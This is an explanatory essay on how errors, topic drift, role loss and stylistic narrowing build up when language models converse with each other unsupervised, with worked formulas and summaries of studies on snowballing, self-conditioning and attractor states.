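# Error accumulation and drift when language models converse with each other unsupervised

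## How models converse with each other and how drift is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly producing a likely next piece and adding it to the passage. Companies train these models further to reply to people as a helpful assistant would, and most conversations with them have been with people. Developers now also connect models to one another. For example, one model books a hotel room from another, two models debate a public policy, or a pair of them produces dialogues for training a third. Such an exchange can run for hundreds of turns (a turn is one message by one speaker) before any person looks at it.

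In long conversations between models, a mistake in an early message can pass into later ones. The conversation can also move gradually away from its starting topic, role, instructions or facts, which researchers call drift. They disagree about how it develops. Some expect errors to compound with every turn, some expect the conversation to settle into patterns typical of the model itself, and others expect models that discuss a problem to catch each other's mistakes. How drift develops affects where a developer should put human checkpoints, where work stops until a person has reviewed it.

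### The conversation loop

A model keeps no memory of a conversation between messages, so the developer's program usually sends the full conversation history with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this as the default. Each message in the history is labeled: "user" normally marks what a person wrote and "assistant" what the model replied. A separate system prompt holds the standing instructions. The labels do not guarantee authorship, because a developer can write earlier "assistant" messages by hand, as Anthropic notes, and a "user" message can hold another model's output.

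That is all two models need in order to converse. Suppose that one system prompt describes a hotel customer and another a hotel clerk. A small program then does the following:

1. It sends the customer model its system prompt and an opening line, and the model writes a message.
2. It sends the clerk model the clerk's system prompt and the customer's message, labelled "user". The clerk model replies as it would to a person.
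3. It adds that reply to the customer's history, again labelled "user", and asks the customer model for its next message.
4. It repeats the exchange until a stopping rule applies.

After ten turns both models read the same ten messages, but with opposite labels. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating dialogues between a simulated client and a responder, turn this into an explicit rule. Their program stores each message under its true speaker. Before it calls the client model, it relabels the client's messages SELF and the responder's PARTNER; before it calls the responder model, it does the reverse. The words and their order stay the same. A program that skips this step and hands both models one transcript with one set of labels gives at least one of them a misleading picture of who said what. Luo and Laban suspect that this mismatch is one reason why agents slip into the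 wrong role. (An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, often with memory and tools.)

The text that a model reads before it writes is its context, and in this loop it grows with every turn. In 2023 Li, Hammoud and colleagues, in *CAMEL*, an early system in which one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, wrote the loop as three equations. Let M(t) be all the messages up to step t, U the instructing agent and A the assistant. Then:

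- next instruction: I(t+1) = U(M(t))
- next solution: S(t+1) = A(M(t), I(t+1))
- new history: M(t+1) = M(t) together with the pair (I(t+1), S(t+1))

Each message depends on all the earlier ones, so a wrong sentence from the third turn is still part of the input at the thirtieth. The cost also grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, which is why Li and colleagues stopped their conversations at 40 messages.

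Some experiments give each model only part of the conversation history. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, gave each model only the other's latest output, with no system prompt. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, gave each of three agents the recent dialogue and older passages retrieved from a long-term store. These choices affect how long an error stays in the models' input, so results from one set-up may not apply to another.

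### What a person normally supplies

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes users who arrive with a purpose, reveal it gradually, phrase the same request in many ways, follow up on unsatisfying answers and leave when they have what they came for. The researchers trained a model to imitate this behaviour, using about 344,000 logged conversations between people and ChatGPT, and compared it with the more common method of telling an assistant model to play the user. They found that better assistants were worse at playing users. On their measure of how varied the opening messages were, real users scored 94%, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 74% when playing the user. Assistant models in this role were also too cooperative, and the paper cites earlier work in which they rarely ended a conversation.

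GPT-4o's success rate on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when it worked with the more realistic simulated user. A conversation between two assistant models can therefore look smoother than the same conversation with a person would, so its smoothness is not evidence of quality.

A person can also draw on information from outside the transcript, such as yesterday's price, an error message on the screen, or a memory that the date in the second paragraph is wrong. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echoing* that human feedback continually steers and grounds an assistant, often subtly, whereas two agents have only their initial instructions. In a closed loop, models read only what they or other models have written. The exchange has no new facts or corrections from outside, no purpose beyond the opening prompts and no natural ending.

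Designers can restore some outside input. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent a tool for ending the conversation, and gave the sellers tools for looking up prices and stock. An agent that checks a real inventory adds information that neither model wrote, so many working systems are only partly closed. The strictest closed loops are laboratory setups that remove every outside influence, which makes them useful for experiments but unrepresentative of most deployed software.

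### Copies, strangers and assembly lines

A conversation between models is called self-play when both speakers are copies of the same model and mixed-play when they are different models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used self-play as a control for mixed-play. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. A model's final message against its own copy served as the baseline, and any departure from it against a different partner gave an estimate of that partner's influence. They also ran self-play conversations in which both agents were neutral discussants, to check that their findings did not come only from assigning the agents opposing sides. Neither kind of conversation changes a model's weights, unlike self-play training, in which developers use a model's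 exchanges with its copies to alter the model.

Debates like these are free conversations that don't have to produce a particular result. In a pipeline, one agent's output is the next one's input. A research agent's notes go to a writing agent, whose draft goes to a checking agent, and an error passes to later agents unless the designer has built a way to send work back. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes how such systems lose, compress or misdirect information while every component still reports success. A summary might keep the recommended dose of a drug but drop the warning about pregnancy, and the agent that reads it would have no sign that anything is missing.

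Conversations also differ in whether the models share a goal. Shekkizhar and colleagues distinguish coordinated teams, whose members share an objective, from pairs such as a buyer and a seller, who have private instructions and partly conflicting interests. A team's work can be judged by whether the product is right, but a sale must also be judged from each side, since a completed sale may be a bad bargain for the person the buying agent represents.

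### Four faults that are easy to confuse

Discussions of drift often treat several faults as one, though they have different causes and need different tests. To see the differences, suppose two agents are preparing a leaflet about a town's stone bridge, which opened in 1847. One agent is the writer, and the other is the editor, told to criticise drafts but never write them.

**False statements** can build on one another while both agents stay on topic and in role. The writer wrongly gives the opening date as 1874. "Good," the editor replies, "and since the railway had arrived by 1874, add a line about the trains." The writer adds it, and the leaflet now has two errors, the second of which depends on the first.

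A conversation can **lose its topic** even if every sentence in it is true. For example, the editor asks where the stone came from. The writer names a quarry, the editor asks who worked there, the writer describes the quarrymen's songs, and six turns later the conversation is about folk music.

Models conversing with each other can lose track of their roles or instructions. For example, an editor model may write, "Here is my new opening paragraph. Let me know what you would like changed," and the writer model may respond with criticisms, so that the two have swapped jobs. Researchers call it echoing when an agent abandons its role to mirror the other speaker. Agents can also keep their roles but stop following an instruction, as when a leaflet with a limit of 200 words has reached 600 by the fifteenth turn.

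**Narrowing of style and ideas.** Models in conversation can keep repeating the same idea in different words, a pattern called semantic collapse. For example, a writer model calls a bridge "a quiet witness to history", and an editor model praises the phrase. The writer changes it to "a silent witness to the town's past" in the next draft and "a patient witness to the passing years" in the one after that.

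These faults can occur separately, and fixing one can make another worse. Fresh subject matter would give the two agents something new to say about the bridge, but it might also lead them back to the quarrymen's songs. Some movement away from earlier content is desirable, as when the editor looks up the date and corrects it.

### The CAMEL failure list

Most of these problems were visible as soon as researchers connected chat models at scale. Li and colleagues paired two agents, both running on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, and generated 25,000 conversations from 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and ten tasks for each combination. They reported four recurring failures:

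- **Role flipping:** the assistant starts giving instructions, and the agent in the user's seat follows them.
- **Repeated instructions:** the assistant hands the instruction back without carrying it out.
- **Empty replies:** the assistant promises to act ("I will...") and then does nothing. Li and colleagues call these "flake replies".
- **Endless loops:** the agents go on thanking each other or saying goodbye. In some cases, the researchers write, the agents were aware of the loop and still could not break out of it.

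Much of the system prompt seems to be a response to this list. It includes the commands "Never flip roles!" and "Never instruct me!", requires the assistant to begin each answer with "Solution:", and gives the instructing agent a code word to declare the task finished. The program also ended a conversation if the assistant issued an instruction or if the instructing agent gave none for three rounds.

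The fixed format later made role flipping easy to count. In *Under the Surface* (2024), researchers searched CAMEL conversations for "Instruction:" in the assistant's messages and "Solution:" in the user agent's. They set aside messages with neither word, which often contained apologies or empty praise. The method takes little effort, but it depends on the format and misses assistants that give orders without the keyword. The researchers found no similar shortcut for detecting digressions from the topic, so they used both human and model judges.

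False statements are not among the four failures. A reader can spot a flipped role or a loop of goodbyes from the transcript alone, but has to check a factual claim to find out that it is wrong. Despite these failures, human raters usually preferred the pair's answers to a single reply from gpt-3.5-turbo. Across 100 tasks, the pair's answer received 76.3% of votes and the single reply 10.4%. The comparison somewhat favors the conversations, because GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed each one into a single solution.

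### Embedding distance

Most recent studies measure drift in a way that does not depend on keywords. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. Ko and Geiping used vectors of 384 numbers, Maiti and colleagues vectors of 768. The usual embedding distance between two texts with vectors u and v is one minus their cosine similarity:

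distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The distance depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

In a two-dimensional example, the opening message has the vector (1, 0) and the reply has (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and the sum of products is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A researcher can track a longer conversation by comparing each message with either the opening message or the one just before it. The table does both for three invented conversations of four messages each.

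| Conversation | Vectors of the four messages | Distance from the start (messages 2, 3, 4) | Distance from the previous message (messages 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.28, 0.96), (−0.35, 0.94) | 0.20, 0.72, 1.35 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Back and forth | (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.72, 0.72 |
| Stuck | (1, 0), (0.28, 0.96), (0.28, 0.96), (0.28, 0.96) | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.72, 0, 0 |

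Drift can be measured by a conversation's distance from its start, which shows how far it has travelled, and by the distance between successive turns, which shows whether it is still moving. A conversation can end far from its first message through a series of small steps, so the distance between turns alone would not reveal the drift. Another can jump between two positions that are equally far from the start, so its distance from the start stays flat. A third can leave its topic at once and then repeat itself, so its distance from the start is large but its later turns are close together.

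Maiti and colleagues used the second measure to find loops. They counted a conversation as converged when the distance between consecutive outputs stayed below a cutoff for three outputs in a row, and they set the cutoff by comparison with conversations they had labelled by hand. By their manual count, 35 of 50 conversations (70%) became repetitive within 50 messages. Some of the other 15 drifted far from the opening sentence, sometimes switching abruptly to code or lists of numbers, and a loop detector would miss this kind of drift. The models were small, had no assistant training, and were limited to 50 tokens (word fragments) per reply, so the 70% rate is weak evidence about current assistants.

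Kong and colleagues computed both distances on blocks of ten rounds and also measured how widely the meanings spread within each block. If the distance from the start levels off while the spread shrinks, they interpret this as narrowing rather than a change of topic. To measure loss of role, Luo and Laban asked the client agent the same questions before and during the conversation, such as what motivates it at this stage of its life, and computed the distance between the later answers and the original ones.

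None of these numbers measures truth. "The bridge opened in 1847" and "The bridge opened in 1874" are almost the same sentence, and an embedding model will normally place them close together. A conversation that repeats the wrong date for fifty turns can score as perfectly stable, while one that corrects it and explains the correction registers movement. The same limit applies to the measures that Hafez and colleagues propose, which estimate how much each message helps to predict the next instead of using embedding distance. They note that a pipeline can do well on these measures while carrying out the wrong task. To catch the wrong date, someone has to compare the leaflet with the town's records, or give an agent the means to do so.

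## The view that errors compound with every turn

Suppose that each step of a task goes wrong with probability e, that steps fail independently of one another, and that nobody repairs a mistake. One step succeeds with probability 1 − e, so all n steps succeed with probability

(1 − e)^n

With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37%, and a 500-step task less than 1%.

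The computer scientist Yann LeCun popularized this argument in March 2023 with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time, and LeCun argued that every token carries some risk of leaving the path to a correct answer. The same calculation applies to a conversation if each step is a turn instead of a token.

The formula also has a more hopeful reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to give the number of steps H that a system can complete with success rate s:

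H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

The task length H that gives an even chance of success is 69 steps at a 1% error rate per step and 693 steps at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so the formula implies no fixed limit on task length.

An older result suggests that errors could grow faster than this. Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's decisions, and in 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that such a program's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver, which never show a car halfway off the road. After one bad turn of the wheel, the program is in a situation its training didn't cover, and it may keep making mistakes. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of about 5 steps in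 error on a 100-step task and about 19 on a 200-step task. If it recovered immediately after each slip, those averages would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Language models face a similar mismatch because they learn mostly from text that people wrote but then continue their own. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) tested this account on text generation and found that errors accumulated as the text got longer. Perplexity, the standard score for how well a model predicts text, did not reflect this because it averages the error per step.

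### Evidence that errors lead to more errors

Several experiments suggest that a mistake already in the text makes the next one more likely, which is worse than the formula's assumption that mistakes are independent.

Zhang, Press and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No" and justified the answer afterwards. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims in this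 way, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

The models could therefore identify most of these errors but wrote them anyway, apparently to stay consistent with their first word. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). The models answered many more questions correctly when asked to reason step by step, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a snowballed claim. The result is ambiguous for two agents in conversation. A second agent that received only the question about 13 would probably get it right, but in the usual loop it reads the false answer and its justification first.

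Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether mistakes in a model's history cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

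The researchers checked each addition against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not make later answers count as errors. Accuracy still declined over successive turns. To find the cause, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Models made more new errors as the researchers inserted more errors into the history. This effect is called self-conditioning, because a model tends to continue the pattern in its context, including the mistakes.

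Models that write out their reasoning before answering were an exception. The Qwen3 models in this mode kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, but that works here because the task requires only the latest total. Telling models to recheck their totals was less useful. It helped Google's Gemma3 models until the extra text filled their context, but the Qwen3 reasoning models made new mistakes while checking.

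Running sums are an artificial task, but Sinha and colleagues also looked for the pattern in other researchers' annotated records of failed agents. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors on repetitive tasks accumulated faster than they would if they were independent. Accuracy typically fell between 10 and 300 items, far below the models' context limits.

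### Getting lost after a wrong guess

In ordinary conversation, an early mistake is often a guess about something the other speaker has not yet mentioned. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. For a mathematics problem, the user might first ask how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mention how many snowballs he wants and how fast they melt.

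Across more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces together as a list kept 95% of their original score, so rewording does not explain the drop. When the pieces came over several turns, models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. Their best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs of the same task grew by 112%.

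Written reasoning did not help here. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models. This may differ from the running-sum experiment because adding the next number doesn't require a model to reconsider anything, whereas these conversations require it to notice that an earlier assumption was wrong and drop it.

One of the study's results counts against the view that errors compound with every turn. Laban and Hayashi split each of 31 instructions at several levels, from two pieces to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces, and finer splitting made little difference, whereas a loss that compounded with every turn should have kept growing. The models seem to lose reliability by committing to an answer before they have all the information, which can happen once, early in the conversation. Repeating the earlier pieces recovered part of the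 loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when the pieces arrived one by one, 65 when the user repeated all earlier pieces at every turn, 77 when the user restated everything at the end, and 93 when it had the full instruction from the start.

Newer models still show the drop. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5, and measured losses of 14 to 22 points out of 100. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51% of 595 failures into successes and 15% of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model can answer differently when the same conversation is rerun. Replacing the replies helped with calls to software tools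 but hurt with programming, where earlier drafts presumably held useful work.

Retrieving documents doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieval improved answers overall, but that every retrieval method still did worse when the question arrived in pieces.

### Some errors matter more than others

Taken literally, a 1% error rate per token would leave only 13% of 200-token replies free of error. Models routinely write much longer passages of working code, so either the true rate is far lower or most slips do no harm. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue for a version of the second explanation. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large majority that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With k key tokens among n, the probability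 of a correct text becomes roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non the much smaller rate for the rest. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. In a text of 1,000 tokens that makes 90 key tokens. If those fail 1% of the time and the others never do, the text is correct 40% of the time. The uniform formula gives about one chance in 23,000.

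This makes the decline much slower but doesn't by itself change its shape. If key tokens are always 9% of the total, doubling the text doubles them, and success still falls exponentially. The stronger conclusion holds only if k grows more slowly than n or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all three quantities on one benchmark.

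Their second objection is that errors cluster. A mistake on a key token can commit the rest of the text to a wrong line, which the model then continues fluently. Suppose 100 conversations of 100 turns each contain 100 wrong turns in total. If the wrong turns fall at random, about 37 conversations have none, but if they all fall in one conversation, the other 99 have none. Self-conditioning and snowballing would both produce such clusters. Evidence that earlier errors make later ones more likely is therefore also evidence against the simple formula, which predicts too few error-free conversations for a given average error rate.

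### What repair does to the curve

The formula's most consequential assumption is that nothing is ever put right. A small model with two states shows how much depends on it. At any turn a conversation is either right or wrong on some point, such as the opening date of a bridge. A right conversation goes wrong with probability a, and a wrong one gets repaired with probability r. If w(t) is the share of conversations that are wrong at turn t, then

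w(t+1) = w(t) × (1 − r) + (1 − w(t)) × a

The share of conversations that are wrong, w, stops changing when as many conversations go wrong each turn as recover, which happens at w = a / (a + r). If errors enter at a rate of a = 2% a turn and are repaired at r = 10%, w is 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%. In the table, every conversation starts without errors.

| Turn | Wrong, no repair | Wrong, 1% repair per turn | Wrong, 10% repair per turn |
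|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| 20 | 33% | 30% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 52% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 17% |
| Long run | 100% | 67% | 17% |

A modest rate of repair turns steady decline into a plateau. However, the first two columns are nearly the same for 20 turns, so a short experiment cannot distinguish permanent errors from ones the models occasionally correct.

The plateau also describes only the share of conversations that are wrong at a given moment. Even with 10% repair, 87% of conversations will have been wrong at some point in 100 turns. That matters little for a draft that someone will read at the end, but it matters a lot if an agent can place an order or delete a file at any turn, because a later correction doesn't undo the action. For steps like these, (1 − e)^n is still the right calculation.

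In real conversations, errors cluster, but average scores level off after a few turns. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) gave five models 238 series of medical questions that patients had posted online, and a judge model compared the replies with physicians' answers. GPT-5 got 6.3% of questions wrong after a fully correct answer and 38.6% wrong after a wrong one. Across the five models, a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a fully correct one. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 64 on the second and 59 on the third, then stayed near 60.

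Some patients' questions are harder throughout, which could explain the higher risk after a mistake even if one error doesn't cause the next. Munnangi and Savage tested this by replacing the models' earlier replies with physicians' replies. If errors in the earlier replies were the main problem, scores should have risen. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell from 59 to 50, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also did worse. Only Claude Haiku clearly improved, by about 4 points. The researchers conclude that most of the decline came from harder follow-up questions. The swap also replaced long replies with much shorter ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, but it shows that a rising error rate in a transcript isn't proof of compounding.

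Length by itself can also be harmless. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models 12 facts to remember and then sent them hundreds of words of distracting text at every turn. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 when its test ended after 142 turns, as did a DeepSeek model after 200. This was simple recall, and the models often restated the facts in their replies, which kept adding correct copies to the context. Self-conditioning may help a model when its history is correct, but an agent that receives only a summary has less of that history to draw on.

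### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, apply the idea of a plateau to drift in general. They compare a tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation and the original goal. At each turn both models assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. The researchers measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

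D = Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y, p(y) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows when the tested model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. If only two tokens are possible, and the tested model gives them 50% each while the reference model gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51.

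They then describe how D changes from turn to turn:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − reminder

The function g stands for the model's systematic tendency to drift further or return. Suppose that g(D) = 2 − 0.5 × D. If D starts at zero and there is no noise, it goes to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4, where g is zero. A reminder that subtracts 0.5 from D at every turn would lower that level to 3. The two-state model has the same form, with repair pulling the conversation back.

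In one experiment, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone within a word limit, while the user asked for increasingly casual changes. In the other, models played customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated shopping and airline conversations. In both experiments, D fluctuated but did not rise steadily. Reminding the customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced their average D by only 6% to 12%, although a judge model's ratings of how well they kept to the goal rose more, from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

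The evidence for a force that pulls the conversation back is weaker than the evidence for a plateau. For the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in D against its current value and took the downward slope as a sign of such a force. Most of the slopes were close to −1, but random variation around a fixed average produces the same slope without any tendency to drift and return. For one model with reminders the slope was −2.4, which would make D swing more widely each turn and never settle. With reminders, the estimated plateau fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. Each rewriting run lasted only eight turns, which could be too short to detect slow growth.

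These conversations also differ from those between two models left alone. The rewriting task used prepared requests, and in τ-bench the researchers held the other agent's replies fixed to compare models, so neither set-up let two drifting models push each other further with every reply. The reminders also came from outside the conversation. Because the reference model reads the same transcript, D can stay low while both models accept a false statement in it. The results show only that one model's behaviour need not get steadily worse over a short exchange, not that a closed loop is stable.

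### Runs that go well or collapse

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. It treats independent compounding as a null model, a baseline to compare results with, and the results it reviews depart from that baseline. Failures tend to come in bursts, and some coding agents show signs of trouble before they fail, so earlier steps in a run affect later ones.

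Their clearest example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly related to how full the model's context was. Chen and colleagues conclude that long tasks tend to end either well or very badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. Most of this evidence comes from single agents using tools, though Laban and Hayashi's wide gap between best and worst runs fits this pattern.

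Averaging over many conversations hides sudden collapses. If 2% of the conversations that are still sound collapse at each turn and none recover, the share still sound after t turns is 0.98^t, the same smooth curve that compounding errors would produce. No single conversation follows that curve, since each one stays sound until it collapses. To tell gradual decay from sudden collapse, a researcher has to follow individual conversations from turn to turn.

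## The view that conversations settle where the model's own habits lead

The two-state model in the previous section explains how drift can level off, but not why movement should be more common in one direction than the other. Some researchers answer that each speaker rebuilds what it receives according to its own habits. Because these habits act at every turn and the starting text enters only once, a long exchange loses what that text supplied and keeps what the speakers tend to produce anyway. On this view, drift leads to an attractor, a pattern that conversations move towards from many starting points and then stay in.

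### How a chain of speakers loses its starting point

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this process in people. In his method of serial reproduction, one person reads a story or looks at a drawing and later reproduces it, a second person works from that version, and so on down a chain. Bartlett wrote in *Experiments on Remembering* (1932, reissued 1995) that a story passed around a group eventually reaches a conventional form that differs between groups. LibreTexts' *Sir Frederick Bartlett’s studies* lists typical changes to a Native American tale he used. "Hunting seals" became "fishing", "canoes" became "boats", and unfamiliar names changed and then vanished. These examples come from one person's repeated recall, not from a chain, but they clearly move from the strange to the familiar.

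According to Wagoner's *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), later psychologists criticised Bartlett's experiments as loose. Wagoner replies that Bartlett was less interested in isolating an external cause than in what a person contributes to a response.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, turned the intuition into a theorem. In their chain, each learner receives some data from the learner before, infers which hypothesis produced the data, and generates new data for the next learner. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before receiving any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

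P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. The learner then samples, adopting each hypothesis with the probability the rule assigns to it. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows longer, the probability that a learner adopts a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability.

Suppose a chain of speakers passes on the year the bridge opened, 1847, but every speaker has a prior of 0.7 for 1874 and 0.3 for 1847. Each speaker has a 90% chance of passing on the year it believes and a 10% chance of passing on the other year.

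- A speaker who hears "1874" believes it with probability 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.95.
- A speaker who hears "1847" still believes 1874 with probability 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21.
- If one speaker believes 1874, the next believes 1847 with probability 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.794, or about 0.12.
- If one speaker believes 1847, the next believes 1874 with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206, or about 0.28.

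The last two numbers are the error and repair rates in the two-state model. In the long run, 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.12), or 70%, of speakers believe 1874, whatever the first speaker believed.

| Speakers after the first | Believing 1874, if the first believed 1847 | Believing 1874, if the first believed 1874 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 88% |
| 2 | 45% | 81% |
| 3 | 55% | 76% |
| 5 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

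The calculation is the same whichever year is true, so the chain moves toward the speakers' leanings whether that corrects an error or introduces one. Careful transmission delays this drift, but only perfect transmission would preserve the starting belief. If speakers pass on their belief correctly 99% of the time, the distance to the 70/30 split takes about 14 speakers to halve, compared with fewer than two at 90%, but the split is the same in both cases.

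Kalish (2007) tested the prediction on people who learned a mathematical function from earlier participants' answers. Over successive participants, the answers converged on the learners' biases, as predicted.

### Where language models depart from the proof

The theorem assumes that learners sample their hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish also worked out what happens if learners always adopt the likeliest one. In the bridge example, a 90% reliable message outweighs a 70% prior, so every speaker believes what it hears, and random errors in the messages eventually make both answers equally likely. If messages are right only 60% of the time, the prior outweighs them, and every later speaker believes 1874. A program that always takes a model's most probable output is closer to these learners than to the ones that sample. Conversations run this way could therefore exaggerate the model's habits or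 barely reflect them, depending on how much each message constrains the reply.

The proof also assumes that each learner sees only the previous learner's data. In the usual conversation loop, both models reread the whole history, including the opening message, so the start keeps having an effect. The learners must also share one prior, which is plausible for two copies of a model but not for two different models. Finally, the chain must be able to leave any state it enters. Two models that begin to repeat a phrase word for word may never stop, and which phrase they repeat can depend on how the conversation started.

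A language model also has no list of prior probabilities. The nearest equivalent is what it writes when its context gives little guidance. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a pull towards a model's habits, but researchers have to find out by experiment how strong that pull is and where it leads.

### Telephone games between models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, repeated Bartlett's design with language models. At each step in a chain, a model received the previous text and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They used six models and 20 human-written texts, and ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, text and instruction, 1,800 chains in all. Software scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

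To locate attractors, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first:

final = I + s × initial

The slope s measures how much of the starting value remains. The attractor lies at I / (1 − s), where I is the intercept, and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose that positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1, follows final = 0.4 + 0.2 × initial. A gloomy text that starts at −1 ends at 0.2, and a cheerful one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6. The attractor lies at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, with a strength of 0.8.

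Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. The attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. This may be partly because a continuation no longer contains the original text after a single step. Two models talking without a set task are doing something closer to continuing than to rephrasing, so their conversations should also have strong attractors.

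Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell almost to zero. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Training appears to shape these habits. Perez and colleagues compared the base and instruction-trained versions of two models. The instruction-trained versions had stronger attractors for toxicity, and their texts tended towards shorter lengths and more difficult wording.

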